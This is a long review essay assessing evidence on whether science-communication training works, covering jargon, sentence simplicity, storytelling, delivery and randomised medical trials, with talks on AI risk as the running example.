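Suppose a company sends twenty of its AI researchers on a two-day communication course. Before the course, each gives a five-minute talk on reward hacking to hospital board members, who score it from 1 to 7. The average score is 4.0. A month later, the researchers give the talk again to different board members, and the average is 4.6. A before-and-after study would report a gain of 0.6.

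Now suppose that twenty similar researchers stayed at work but gave talks on the same two days:

| Group | First talk | Second talk | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the course | 4.0 | 4.6 | +0.6 |
| Stayed at work | 4.1 | 4.6 | +0.5 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +0.1 |

The researchers who stayed behind had also given the talk once. They had seen which sentence puzzled the board members and had a month to think of a better one. The course therefore accounts for only the remaining 0.1 of the 0.6 gain. If the untrained group had stayed at 4.1, the course's effect would be the whole 0.6. If that group had got worse, perhaps because a product launch had exhausted everyone, the effect would be larger still.

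The choice of trainees can produce a false gain too. A manager might send the twenty people whose first talks scored lowest to training. Some would be poor speakers, but others would have had a bad day or an unsympathetic panel, and their next scores would probably be higher even without training. This effect is called regression to the mean. An untrained control group with equally low first scores would show the same gain.

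The Connecticut figures roughly follow this pattern, but a control group probably would not have removed the gains at Washington as well. A quarter of a point is about 4% of the distance from 1 to 7, while a full step on the Engage scale is a third of that scale's range. The Engage gain is therefore about eight times as large, before subtracting any improvement a control group might have shown. The two scales are not interchangeable, but untrained students would have had to improve enormously in six weeks to account for a change of that size. Some of the difference between the two results must come from how the teams taught, tested or scored.

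### Why the results might differ

The most obvious difference is the task. Engage students described their own research and had about four weeks to improve the description while learning techniques they could apply to it. The Connecticut trainees practised explaining their research but answered a general question about science in the test, so they could not reuse an analogy or opening that had worked in class.

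Both tests are fair, but they measure different things. A researcher who plans to give the same twenty-minute talk on AI risk to forty local councils would benefit from a course that improves that talk. One who will answer questions from a legislative committee needs to explain things without rehearsal, and the Engage result is weak evidence about whether training helps with that.

Preparation might matter as much as the choice of question. Capers, Oeldorf-Hirsch and colleagues report in *What Did They Learn?* that the Connecticut trainees seemed to improvise their final answers, as they had at the beginning. The trainees had known the question for 15 weeks and had learned several ways to prepare for it, and their teachers were astonished that they hadn't used them. Capers and colleagues suspect that the trainees confused understanding how to communicate with being able to do it. They call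 this an anecdotal observation, and nobody recorded how long trainees or controls spent preparing.

Another explanation is that the Connecticut trainees may have had less reason to prepare. They recorded a video in a studio for strangers, while the Engage students gave their second talk in front of their classmates and about eight members of the programme's board. If the Connecticut trainees could have done well but did not make the effort, their course taught them more than the ratings show. It still did not get them to use what they knew when nobody required it, and most invitations to explain something come with no teacher to require it. An analysis of the transcripts found less jargon after training but no significant increase in stories or analogies.

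The choice of raters probably favoured Engage. Seven of the 17 reviewers were founders or former students of the programme, and two more worked in fields related to science communication. They did not know which videos came first, but they knew what the course taught. All the reviewers also received a guide with two example videos, one excellent and one with plenty of room for improvement, and they scored the same five skills that Engage teaches. A reviewer who is asked whether a speaker explained why the research matters will reward a sentence that does so, even if it would not interest a stranger. The Connecticut viewers had no guide and had to say whether the talk had made them more interested themselves, which is a harder test to pass.

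The use of insiders as reviewers cannot explain all of the improvement, because the Missouri panel was drawn from the public and still preferred the later talks. Eight of the Engage reviewers also had no training in science communication. If those eight saw as much improvement as the alumni did, the objection that the reviewers were insiders would be much weaker.

All three courses were voluntary, so selection affects all of them. Engage accepted about 40% of applicants in the years after it began to limit places. In Connecticut, students had to ask for permission to enrol, and the teachers preferred those who were well into their research. As with the Kentucky fellows, such enthusiasm weakens a before-and-after study, but it is less of a problem for the Connecticut result. The controls there had volunteered to be filmed for money and had not asked for months of communication training, so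 they were presumably less enthusiastic than the trainees. If enthusiasm improves performance, the comparison should have favoured the trainees, yet they did barely better than the controls.

The remaining explanation is that 29 pairs were too few to reveal a real effect. A rough calculation shows how large an effect the Connecticut team could reasonably have expected to detect. For each pair, take the trainee's gain and subtract the control's gain. If speakers' average scores have a standard deviation of *s*, and the correlation between a speaker's first and second scores is *r*, these differences have a standard deviation of

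2*s*√(1 − *r*),

provided the two members of a pair improve independently. In the final videos, the standard deviations of the trainees' scores ran from 0.65 for engagement to 0.81 for clarity, so 0.7 is a reasonable value for *s*. The value of *r* is an assumption. Good speakers tend to stay good, but different people rated the two videos and disagreed a lot, so 0.5 seems plausible. The differences then have a standard deviation of 0.99, and their average over 29 pairs has a standard error of 0.99/√29, or 0.18.

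The true advantage has to be about 2.9 standard errors, or 0.53 of a point, for there to be a four-in-five chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The required advantage would be about 0.4 of a point if *r* were 0.7, and about 0.6 if *r* were 0.3.

The speakers did not differ by much to begin with, so an extra half point out of seven would lift a middling speaker above roughly three-quarters of the others. Many organisations would pay for that. On this estimate, the experiment is good evidence that the course did not improve its students dramatically, but rather weak evidence against a modest improvement.

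Rubega and colleagues are more confident. They argue that any effect their sample was too small to detect probably wouldn't matter, and point out that the most and least improved trainees differed by no more than about half a point on most statements. Their model uses every rating of every statement, so it may well be more precise than the calculation above. But models of this kind pull individual estimates towards the group average. This is sensible when each video has only about ten raters, though it can make the trainees look more alike than they were.

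Engage's small sample is a separate problem. With 14 students, luck can make a gain look larger than it is, and evaluators are more likely to publish a large gain than a disappointing one. *How to talk about science in ways that are comprehensible and interesting?* (2025), an evaluation of a German course, suggests that this may be one reason the earlier studies conflict. It also suggests that trainees may acquire knowledge they do not use, which fits what the Connecticut teachers saw in the studio.

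More than one of these explanations could be true. The task and the scoring look the most important, because they could make the gains differ in size even if both courses were equally good. Engage students worked on one talk, which reviewers scored against what the course taught, whereas the Connecticut trainees gave an unpractised answer to people who knew nothing about the lessons.

### What the Connecticut result means

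In an article for The Conversation, Rubega, Capers and Wyss, who taught the Connecticut course, argue that students still leave it much more aware of the dangers of jargon, complicated sentences and too many caveats. But that awareness doesn't change their speech enough for an audience to notice.

The teachers think the trainees needed more practice. Between the two recordings, each trainee had no more than two chances to plan an interview, give it, review it and reflect on what went wrong. The course took 75 hours, while Rubega, Capers and Wyss mention the writer Malcolm Gladwell's claim that complex skills can take 10,000 hours to learn.

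Trainees may well need more practice, but the experiment gives no direct evidence of this, because the team did not vary the amount of practice to see whether those who practised more improved more. A course that had trainees practise the wrong things would have produced the same scores. The hypothesis also has to account for the large improvement that reviewers saw by the sixth week of Engage, and the one that the Missouri panel saw after eight hours of workshops and some work on a talk. It could do so if a few weeks are enough to improve one talk but not to make someone better at explaining in general. That is plausible, but no one has tested both in the same group of trainees.

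Rubega and colleagues also ask how likely less qualified trainers are to produce a visible improvement in a day, given that experienced teachers could not do so in a whole semester. This is a reasonable challenge to workshops that promise to make people good communicators, but it applies less to a workshop spent preparing a specific talk that a researcher is about to give.

The course may also have succeeded in ways the ratings did not detect. In UConn Today's *Testing the Success of Their Communication Class, Scientists are Surprised*, Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, the team's communication researcher, suggests that the team might not be measuring the right things. She points out that speakers can have many aims, and that the team chose to concentrate on clarity, trustworthiness and engagement. Rubega and colleagues defend that choice by arguing that speakers need all three to achieve any other aim.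 They also doubt that all 16 statements would have failed to detect a real difference in performance.

But none of the statements tested whether the viewers had learned how the scientific process works. Viewers reported whether they felt confused, which is useful to know, but a few questions at the end would have tested their understanding directly. For example, viewers could have been asked to spot what was wrong with a badly designed experiment. The Connecticut result is therefore about how speakers came across, as are the results from Engage and, as far as the press accounts go, Missouri.

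Audience ratings also can't show whether a talk is accurate if the audience cannot check its content. The German evaluators give the example of Amy Cuddy's TED talk on "power posing", the idea that people can benefit from standing in a confident posture. The talk, which is full of vivid examples and compelling stories, had more than 74 million views by June 2025. Many scientists consider the research behind it highly questionable, but viewers who gave the talk top marks for clarity and engagement might still have been right. Listeners have even less chance of checking what they hear about a subject like AI risk, so evaluators would need specialists to mark accuracy as well as members of the public to say whether they could follow.

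### Newer evaluations and a better test

Searches of the research literature found no later experiment that combines audience ratings with an untrained comparison group, and none that assigned researchers to training at random. Harrington, McWilliams and colleagues (2024), in *A new approach for increasing graduate students’ science communication capacity and confidence*, still describe research on whether such training works as scarce. They developed a writing programme at the University of Rhode Island in which science students take courses, do an internship and tutor other writers. *Development and assessment of the STEM storytellers program* describes a year-long speaking programme whose evaluators used a published rubric for scoring public speaking. Using a published rubric makes it easier to compare courses than using a form written for a single course.

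The German evaluation is the most recent of these. Researchers at the Technische Universität Braunschweig gave 44 master's students a one-day course and recorded 39 of them explaining a research project to an imaginary acquaintance without a degree. Coders counted the techniques the students used before and after the course. The students used some techniques more often afterwards, but no member of the public rated the talks and there was no control group. The evaluators considered asking an audience but decided against it, partly because of the cost and partly because students might have felt less safe making mistakes during the course if they knew strangers would judge their videos.

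Those are real obstacles, but random assignment need not be one. Rubega and colleagues say that they could not randomise because they could not force unwilling students to take the course. But they did not need unwilling students, because the course had a waiting list every year, and by the third year the list was longer than the class. The teachers could have drawn lots among suitable applicants and offered the rest a place the following autumn. Trainees and controls would then have been equally keen to learn, and a year's delay is a small inconvenience for a free course.

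Such a trial could give each person two tasks: a prepared talk on their own research and an unfamiliar question with no time to prepare. If training improved only the prepared talk, that would explain much of the difference between the Connecticut and Washington results. Viewers could rate the speaker and answer questions about the content.

Under the same assumptions as before, a study would need about 125 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of a quarter of a point. One university with ten trainees a year would need more than twelve years to find that many. Several universities teaching the same course could do it in two or three years, and they could reduce the number of speakers needed by recruiting more viewers for each video.

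## Which habits change with training, and do they matter?

An audience's score for a talk can fail to reflect changes in the speaker's habits. A speaker might drop most of her jargon after a course and still get the same marks because she speaks in a monotone. Capers and colleagues therefore went back to the Connecticut videos, in which trainees had improved hardly more than untrained controls. They transcribed all 116 recordings, and two assistants counted how often each speaker paused, stuttered, smiled or moved.

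Counts like these can show that a habit changed, but not that the change helped anyone. The best evidence of benefit comes from experiments that give different readers different versions of the same text.

### Jargon after training

Of the habits, cutting jargon has the best evidence. Trainees used jargon words 4.7 times per talk before the Connecticut course and 3.3 times after it, while controls went from 5.1 to 4.9. The number of different jargon words per talk fell from 2.2 to 1.5 among trainees and stayed at 2.0 among controls. Eleven trainees used jargon seven or more times in their first talk, and five did in their second.

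The statistics are less firm than those figures suggest. Capers and colleagues used one-sided tests, which test for a change in only one direction. This halves the p-value, the probability of seeing a change at least that large if the course had no effect. Their p-values were 0.031 for total uses of jargon and 0.045 for the number of different jargon words. Two-sided tests would have given about 0.06 and 0.09, both above the usual 0.05 threshold, though one-sided tests are defensible here because nobody expects a communication course to increase jargon.

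They also tested trainees and controls separately. A significant change in one group but not the other doesn't show that the two changes differ. For example, the trainees' score for analytical language, which software calculated from transcripts, rose significantly from 43.0 to 50.9. The trainees' results alone would suggest that the course caused this rise, but the controls' score rose by 12 points. For jargon, the trainees' fall was about 1.2 uses larger than the controls' fall. The published test results imply a standard error of roughly one use for that difference, so it could easily be due to chance.

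Jargon also fell after the German one-day course, by about 0.28 of a standard deviation, compared with about 0.36 in Connecticut. *How to talk about science in ways that are comprehensible and interesting?* reports a one-sided p-value of 0.051 for the fall and therefore treats the effect as unconfirmed, whereas the Connecticut result was significant at the 5% level. Together, the two results make a small reduction fairly likely. The Connecticut controls also suggest that giving the same talk twice doesn't reduce jargon by itself.

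Neither course eliminated jargon. Most Connecticut trainees still used some at the end, and a few of the German students explained one technical term with another.

### How the De-Jargonizer scores a text

Capers and colleagues identified jargon with the De-Jargonizer, an online program. Its developers counted the words in about 250,000 articles on the BBC's websites from 2012 to 2015 (Rakedzon, Segev and colleagues, 2017, *Automatic jargon identifier for scientists engaging with the public*). The program classes a word as common if it appeared more than 1,000 times in those articles ("behavior"), mid-frequency if it appeared 50 to 1,000 times ("protein"), and jargon if it appeared fewer than 50 times ("dendritic").

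If a text has *N* words, of which *M* are mid-frequency and *R* are rare enough to count as jargon, then

score = 100 − 100 × (½*M* + *R*) / *N*.

A text made up entirely of common words scores 100. Suppose a 300-word talk has 16 mid-frequency words and five jargon words. Counting each mid-frequency word as half and each jargon word as one gives a total of 13, and the score is 95.7. If the speaker replaces two of the jargon words with short phrases that each contain two mid-frequency words, the talk has 20 mid-frequency words and three jargon words. The total is still 13, so the score hardly changes.

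Capers and colleagues' trainees used less jargon after the course, but their average score barely changed, from 95.9 to 96.3. The researchers attribute this to trainees replacing rare words with fairly uncommon ones instead of everyday ones. The averages suggest another reason too. The talks were about 310 words long, so using 1.4 fewer jargon words could raise the score by only about 0.45, and it rose by 0.4. Speakers' scores differed by about two points, mostly because of mid-frequency words, which makes a gain of half a point hard to detect.

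The count also helps explain why the Connecticut audience noticed so little. Rakedzon and colleagues cite research suggesting that readers need to know about 98% of the words in a text to understand it accurately, which leaves room for 2% jargon. The trainees were already at about 1.5% before the course, so jargon probably wasn't the main problem with their talks. However, that figure depends on a list the team edited by hand, removing everyday words such as "toaster" and "yummy" and adding a few such as "hypothesis".

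Scientists' writing often contains much more jargon. Rakedzon and colleagues ran the program on 5,000 pairs of abstracts and lay summaries from two journals that tell authors to avoid complex terms in the summaries wherever possible. Jargon made up 17% of the words in the abstracts and 12% in the summaries in *PLOS Genetics*, compared with 10% and 8% in *PLOS Computational Biology*. The scientists had evidently tried to follow the instruction, but most of the jargon remained.

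A program that only counts words can't detect when a familiar word has an unfamiliar meaning. Rakedzon and colleagues found that it classified "fatigue" as mid-frequency in a text about metal. It would probably also accept "policy" as familiar in the specialist's account of reward hacking. It also can't detect whether the speaker explained a word before using it. Its developers checked it against other word lists and types of text, but left it to future research to test whether readers understand high-scoring texts better.

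### Whether less jargon helps

Shulman and Bullock (2020), in *Don't dumb it down*, tested the effect of jargon on 393 American adults in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. Each person read about the virus, flood risk, or federal emergency policy. Half saw a version with 20 technical terms, and the other half saw simpler words or explanations instead. Readers rated the versions with jargon as less easy, by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale for emergency policy and 0.47 for floods, but jargon made no significant difference for Covid-19.

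Shulman and Bullock think people will work through difficult language when the subject is urgent enough. That is plausible, but they did not vary urgency separately from subject. Americans were also hearing pandemic vocabulary every day by late March 2020, so some of it may no longer have been jargon to them. An explainer who relies on urgency should at least check that the audience feels it.

Shulman and Bullock also conclude that jargon reduced persuasion on the two less urgent subjects, but their figures are more mixed. In their statistical model, jargon lowered credibility by making the text harder to read. But among readers who found the text equally easy, those who saw jargon rated it 0.35 of a point more credible. Added together, the two effects make the jargon version slightly more credible on all three subjects. Readers may take technical words as a sign that the writer knows the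 subject, which would partly support the belief that jargon sounds professional.

None of this measures understanding, which is the explainer's goal. *Don't dumb it down* cites earlier experiments in which jargon made readers' understanding less accurate. *Better Writing in Scientific Publications Builds Reader Confidence and Understanding* reports an experiment with research abstracts in several styles. Average understanding rose from 47.9% with the most traditional style to 57.9% with the most accessible, and readers' confidence rose from 44.1% to 58.3%. The accessible abstracts were also more engaging, so using fewer technical terms may explain only part of the gain.

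Explaining a term in passing may not solve the problem. Shulman and Bullock describe earlier experiments in which readers resisted or ignored a text full of jargon even when it came with definitions. Readers apparently took the unfamiliar words as a sign that the text would be hard work. This is a reason to explain an idea before naming it, as the passage for the hospital board did with reward hacking. The experiments did not test that order, however.

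Some technical words are still worth teaching to the public. *Ten simple rules for scientists engaging in science communication* advises against removing all jargon, because a well-chosen term can educate an audience or make it feel included. A course that rewards trainees only for using less jargon would discourage them from introducing such terms.

### Easier sentences

Simpler sentences seem harder to teach than simpler words. Capers and colleagues scored the transcripts with Flesch Reading Ease, a formula that uses word and sentence length and gives easier texts higher scores. The trainees averaged 59.0 before the course and 60.6 after it, which is not a significant change. Students' sentences got longer after the German course, from an average of 19.1 words to 21.0. They also spoke for longer, perhaps because they had spent the day thinking about what to say.

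The German evaluators suggest that people form spoken sentences largely automatically and may need more than a day to change how they do it. Connecticut's 15 weeks of training did not change it either. But both measurements are rough, because speech has no full stops and the length of a spoken sentence depends partly on where the transcriber ends it.

The easier a transcript was to read, the less the Connecticut viewers agreed that the subject was relevant to their interests. Every speaker had answered the same question, so the choice of subject can't explain this. Capers and colleagues suggest that scientists who speak to policymakers, for example, may have to balance simple language against seeming relevant and credible. They may be right, but viewers rated 16 statements, so one such correlation could appear by chance. The simplest talks may also have been the vaguest, and a formula based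 on word length doesn't measure vagueness.

There is better evidence that easy text has a drawback. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) reviews experiments on the "easiness effect". In one, lay readers saw arguments about medical claims written with either technical terms or familiar words. Those who read the easy version agreed with the claims more, trusted their own judgement more and felt less need to ask an expert. The effect occurred even when the text came from an obviously unreliable source. Telling readers that a subject was complex or disputed reduced the effect but did not remove it.

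Scharrer and colleagues gave four short texts to 43 students who firmly believed that people are causing climate change. Easy wording affected the students' judgement only when the text agreed with them. Reading a text that contradicted them may have reminded them how little they knew. The sample was small, and all the students held the same belief, so the pattern might not hold for people who are less sure.

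The easiness effect is a problem for anyone who wants to explain without persuading. Plain words make an argument easier to follow, but also more convincing, whether or not it is sound. It makes sense to state plainly, as part of the explanation, what experts disagree about. Difficult language would be a worse remedy, since people can't find the faults in an argument they can't follow.

### Examples, analogies and stories

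The two courses seemed to give different results for examples and stories. In Connecticut, Capers counted 17 of 29 trainees who used at least one story, metaphor or analogy before the course and 22 afterwards. Rubega, counting independently, found 16 and 21. Neither increase was statistically significant. After the German course, significantly more students used concrete examples or comparisons, and more of them tried to make the subject enjoyable or explained why it mattered to the listener. All the students gave their talks a clear structure before the course, so that number could not rise.

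The Connecticut result does not show that people can't learn to use stories. For jargon, Capers and colleagues used a one-sided test that compared each trainee's two talks. For stories, they used a two-sided test that treated the first and second talks as if they came from different people, which makes a change harder to detect. If five trainees had started using stories and none had stopped, a one-sided paired test would have given a p-value of 0.031, the same as for jargon. If seven had started and two had stopped, the p-value would have been 0.09. We can't tell from the published totals which case is closer to what happened.

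The tasks also differed. The German students had spent much of the day working out how to explain the project they were tested on, usually a bachelor's thesis, whereas the Connecticut question was unrehearsed and had no obvious characters or events. As with the audience ratings, trainees seem to improve at what they rehearse, but it remains unproven that the improvement carries over to explanations they haven't rehearsed.

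Counting examples is also a crude way to judge them, because a comparison can mislead. The German evaluators mention the saying that brains are computers, which can make people feel they understand when they don't.

Connecticut viewers gave higher marks for clarity to speakers who used stories or comparisons. This doesn't show that the stories or comparisons caused the higher marks, because a speaker who thinks of a good example probably understands the audience better in other ways too. Experiments that assign people to read either a story or an essay avoid this problem. *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts* (Mar, Li and colleagues, 2021) combined the results from 37 articles. People understood and remembered stories better than essays, by an average of 0.55 of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average story reader did better than about 71%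 of essay readers. The advantage was 0.72 for memory and 0.48 for comprehension, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

The average may be too high, because small, imprecise studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that disappointing results may have gone unpublished. Results also varied widely, and some studies found that essays did better than stories. Adults gained somewhat less from stories than children did, though this difference was not significant either.

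A more basic problem is that most of the studies did not try to match the content of the story and the essay. Stories are usually about familiar things such as friendship and conflict, while essays introduce new ideas and vocabulary. People may therefore remember a story about a lost dog better than an essay about glaciers, even if a story about glaciers would be no easier to understand than the essay. Eight studies tried to control for content. Their average effect was almost the same, at 0.57, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.13 to 1.27, so the results are compatible with a very large advantage or none.

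Freeman, Tanase and colleagues (2024), in *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?*, ran a larger and more closely matched experiment. They gave 1,309 people in Britain the same facts about a fictional drug, either in bullet points or as a journalist's account of investigating it for a friend with the disease. The results were much less impressive than the average from Mar and colleagues:

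| Measure | Bullet points | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Facts remembered, out of 10 | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Comprehension with the text available, out of 5 | 3.01 | 3.06 |
| Feeling of having understood, out of 7 | 4.84 | 5.08 |
| Engagement, out of 7 | 4.48 | 4.65 |
| Support for licensing the drug, out of 100 | 63.1 | 58.4 |

All the differences were significant except the one in comprehension. The narrative made people feel that they understood more without measurably improving their comprehension. Its readers also took longer, 3.6 minutes on average against 2.3, which may explain why they remembered a quarter of a fact more. In a three-minute talk, the story would take time from other material.

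### When a story persuades without informing

The result in the bottom row of the table is the most troubling. Freeman and colleagues tried to write a narrative that would not influence the decision by balancing the drug's benefits and risks, avoiding emotional language and telling the story of an inquiry without recommending an answer. Readers found the narrative no more persuasive than the bullet points, yet their support for the drug was nearly five points lower.

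A story can persuade in ways that readers are unlikely to notice. According to the research Freeman and colleagues review, people think of fewer counterarguments while following a story, and they may adopt the views of a character they identify with. A story about one patient also does not show how typical that patient is. In one experiment, people read that bypass surgery helps 75% of patients with angina. Some then read one account from a patient it had helped and one from a patient it had not. Others read three favourable accounts and one unfavourable one. The second group chose surgery more often, although both groups had seen the same percentage.

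The objection is serious for explainers because individual cases make good stories partly by being unusual. Someone could remember every step of a story about an AI system that deceives its makers and still not know whether experts consider it likely. Such a story can frighten listeners, but it leaves out the fact they most need to judge the risk.

*(Escaping) the paradox of scientific storytelling* argues that when scientists want to pass on knowledge or change behaviour, oversimplifying the story doesn't much matter as long as they meet that larger goal. This argument works for a healthy-eating campaign, where the facts are fairly settled and the aim is openly to persuade. It is much less convincing when experts disagree, because a listener can learn one side's story and still be no better able to choose between the sides.

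Another reply is to choose a safer kind of story. Freeman and colleagues used a process narrative, which describes how someone reached a decision instead of celebrating the result. Earlier research on breast cancer had found that such stories led patients to spend longer looking for information. Using a process narrative is a sensible precaution, but the drug experiment shows that it doesn't guarantee neutrality.

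A better defence is that a plain list can also mislead. In the drug experiment, the bullet points mentioned "a significant difference in the risk of blindness", while the narrative listed blindness among the most common serious side effects. One reader of the bullet points wondered whether the drug had made people go blind. Freeman and colleagues think the bullet points' wording may have made the risk less obvious. If so, the people who read the narrative were better informed.

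Freeman and colleagues' own figures don't fit that explanation very well. On a memory question about blindness, 34.4% of narrative readers wrongly answered that nobody had reported it as a side effect, compared with 27.5% of list readers. They also consider whether the narrative made the risks feel more real, since its readers rated the language as more emotional. But no group got the facts in a format known to be neutral, so the experiment can't show which version distorted the decision.

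The objection therefore justifies checking stories, but not banning them. An explainer can give the numbers alongside the story, say whether the case is typical, and ask a few listeners how likely they now think the outcome is. If their answers are far from what the explainer meant to convey, the story needs changing, even if they enjoyed it.

### Delivery

Capers and colleagues counted trainees' delivery habits and found that none changed after the course. They paused, stuttered, smiled, said "um" and moved about as much as before, and the trainees' voices were no livelier.

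Audiences seem to care about delivery. Speakers with a more varied tone got higher ratings for clarity, credibility and especially engagement. Smiling also went with higher ratings, while pauses and fillers went with lower ones. People who spoke faster scored higher for clarity, which conflicts with the usual advice to slow down. The evidence on gestures is unclear because the article's abstract links hand movements to lower ratings for clarity and credibility, but its table of results links them only to higher ones.

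These correlations don't show that coaching would help. Someone who knows what to say next will pause less, speak faster and probably look happier than someone who is struggling. If poor preparation causes both the pauses and the low marks, training the speaker to pause less would not fix the cause. This explanation is plausible because the Connecticut teachers saw little sign that their trainees had prepared for the second recording.

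The course is also a weak test of whether delivery can be taught, because it spent most of its time on what journalists had understood from interviews. Improvisation courses focus much more on delivery, but nobody has yet compared recordings of their trainees with recordings of similar untrained people to see whether tone or hesitation changed.

### Popular writing

Writers have an advantage over speakers because they can go back and fix a sentence. *Assessing and improving L2 graduate students' popular science and academic writing* (Rakedzon and Baram-Tsabari, 2017) studied 177 non-native English-speaking science and engineering students who took a 14-week academic writing course. At the beginning and end of the semester, each student wrote an abstract for other academics and a press release for the public. Both kinds of writing improved significantly.

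The size of the group is encouraging, and so is the compulsory attendance. Trainees in nearly all the other programmes had applied to take part, whereas this course presumably included many students who wouldn't have chosen it. The result is therefore some evidence that training can work on people who didn't volunteer.

It is less clear how much of the improvement was in explaining. The students' English also improved significantly, and better grammar would make a press release easier to read even if the writer had learned nothing about the public. The study compared students before and after the training, so a semester of other work in English could also have contributed.

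*To make a long story short* describes the rubric behind the scores, a list of criteria with a mark for each. The two researchers based it partly on the course material, so it has the same weakness as the Engage scoring guide. A fairer test would give members of the public the students' first and last press releases, shuffled and undated, and ask them questions about the research.

Writing may well be a better place than speech to start changing habits. A student can paste a draft into the De-Jargonizer, see the rare words in red and decide what to do with each, which nobody can do in the middle of an interview. But no study has compared teaching the same habits in both forms, and a researcher who learns to revise drafts might still use just as much jargon aloud.

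### Which habits can be taught

No habit has yet passed a strict test, in which trainees change significantly more than similar people without training. Some have come much closer than others:

| Habit | After training | Effect on audiences |
|---|---|---|
| Using less jargon | Small fall after two courses | Text feels easier, and readers probably understand more |
| Giving examples and saying why the subject matters | Increase on a rehearsed topic after one course | Little direct evidence from the courses |
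| Telling stories or using analogies | Small, uncertain increase after one course | Better memory, uncertain gain in understanding, risk of persuading |
| Using simpler sentences | No improvement after two courses | Easier to follow, but readers may become overconfident |
| Improving voice and manner | No change after one course | Goes with higher ratings, cause unknown |
| Writing for the public | Higher scores after one compulsory course | Readers' understanding not tested |

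The safest promise a course can make is that trainees will use slightly less jargon. It can probably also promise that they will give more examples and say more often why the subject matters, at least when they prepare a subject they know they will have to explain. The evidence so far that training leads to simpler sentences is discouraging, and a trainer who claims to teach them should have to show transcripts.

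Training in storytelling and delivery has not yet been tested fairly. A fair test of storytelling would need more trainees, a subject with events to recount, and scores for whether each story made the point clearer. A test of delivery would need a course that spends serious time on it and a comparison group of untrained speakers. A test of popular writing would need to include readers.

These counts don't measure the harder parts of explaining, which are also the skills that an explanation of AI risk depends on most. Nobody recorded whether trainees left out the right details, chose analogies that suited the listener, or kept the important qualifications, such as "probably", and dropped the unimportant ones. Software can count rare words in a few seconds, but checking these skills takes both an expert to judge the qualifications and a layperson to judge the analogies.

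## How much can longer practice and feedback achieve?

The Connecticut teachers thought their trainees needed more practice than a 75-hour course could give them. Medicine is a good place to test that idea because researchers there have evaluated communication training on far more people and often assigned them to it at random. The results only partly support the view that courses fail because they are short, and one of the most successful medical courses lasted three days.

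### Three days with cancer doctors

In *Efficacy of a Cancer Research UK communication skills training model for oncologists* (2002), Fallowfield, Jenkins and colleagues randomly divided 160 cancer doctors from 34 British centres into four groups. One group took a course, another received written feedback on their consultations, a third had both and the fourth had neither. The researchers filmed each doctor with six to ten patients before the training and three months after it, with 2,407 patients taking part in total.

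During the residential course, doctors worked in groups of three to five with a facilitator and actors who played patients. They watched films of their own consultations, chose the communication problems that mattered most to them, and worked on at least one by rehearsing it with an actor and reviewing the recording with the group. To measure the results, raters classified every remark in two of each doctor's real consultations from each round of filming.

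Doctors who had taken the course asked 34% more focused questions than those who had not. They also expressed empathy 69% more often and responded better to patients' cues. They asked 24% fewer leading questions, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Written feedback did not noticeably change how the doctors talked, although it was unusually thorough. Each doctor received an analysis of their own consultations, patients' comments and satisfaction scores, and a comparison of how much the doctor thought patients had understood with how much the patients said they had. Tullis and Feder's results suggest that experts need this kind of fresh evidence about their listeners. The feedback may have corrected the doctors' beliefs about their patients, but the main results did not measure that.

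Three days is much less than 75 hours, so length can't be the main reason this course changed behaviour more clearly than the Connecticut one. The doctors practised the kind of conversation that the researchers later filmed, and they had such conversations every working day. The Connecticut trainees were asked a question they had not practised and apparently did not prepare for. The raters in the British trial also counted the behaviours the course had taught, and with 160 doctors they could detect smaller changes.

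Many of the doctors were senior, and Fallowfield and colleagues concluded that clinical experience does not resolve such problems. Likewise, a researcher who has given public talks for twenty years may have been repeating the same mistakes.

A year after the second round, the team filmed 74 of the 80 trained doctors again. *Enduring impact of communication skills training* (2003) reports that they had kept their improved questioning and still responded appropriately to 54% of patients' cues, compared with 58% at three months. They also summarised information more often, 2.43 times per consultation instead of 1.76. By then the researchers had offered the course to the untrained doctors too, so there was no comparison group, and the late gains may be partly due to another year of practice.

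The 81% drop in interruptions, the headline figure from that follow-up, was a fall from 32 to six across 148 consultations, so interruptions were already uncommon. Expressions of empathy fell by more than half, from 3.22 per consultation to 1.49. At three months, the trained doctors had expressed empathy 69% more often than the untrained doctors, so a fall of that size would leave them about a fifth below the untrained doctors, assuming the untrained doctors had not changed. Fallowfield and colleagues rewatched the films with the steepest falls and saw doctors nodding or touching patients instead of speaking. This may explain the drop, but they looked for an explanation only after seeing it, and their coding system recorded few gestures.

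The habit of checking whether the patient had understood did not change at all during that year. It is probably the most useful habit on the list for an explainer.

### What patients notice

*Factors affecting patient and clinician satisfaction with the clinical consultation*, which covers the same 160 doctors, reports a positive but not statistically significant effect of training on patients' satisfaction. Their satisfaction depended most on how they felt about the wait to see the doctor.

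An American trial led by the physician J. Randall Curtis, published in 2013, included 391 trainee doctors and 81 trainee nurse practitioners. The researchers randomly assigned 232 of them to eight four-hour sessions, in which they practised conversations about serious illness and dying with actors. The other 240 had their usual education. The main test was patients' later ratings of the trainees' communication on 17 items, each from 0 to 10.

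The average was 6.5 for trainees who had taken the course and 6.3 for those who had not. After adjustment, the difference was 0.4 of a point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 0.9, so the course may have helped a little or not at all. Patients' families saw no difference. The trained group's patients scored 2.2 points higher on a 24-point scale of depressive symptoms, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

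The trainees did seem to have learned something. *Interprofessional communication skills training for serious illness*, by Bays, Engelberg and colleagues, evaluated the same team's workshop by having 145 trainees talk to actors before and after it. Their scores improved on eight of 11 behaviours. The study had no untrained comparison group, but the two results together suggest that people can get better at a simulated conversation without real patients noticing.

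Alex Smith, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, suggests that the training may have been too brief, that people need continuing practice and feedback, and that talking to an actor in a quiet room is unlike talking to a patient while a pager goes off every three minutes. He finds these explanations more plausible than the idea that patients have never learned to judge communication. The rise in depressive symptoms was concentrated among patients of first-year doctors, and Smith suspects that the course gave these trainees the confidence to start difficult conversations but not the skill to handle them. If he is right, increased self-efficacy did harm. But patients may also feel worse because they have finally understood a bad prognosis, and the depression scores can't show which explanation is correct.

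In an interview titled *Medical Residents and Nurse Practitioners*, Curtis said that ratings did rise among patients in poor health, for whom such conversations matter most. However, the trial found no gain overall, so the gain in this one group needs confirmation before anyone relies on it.

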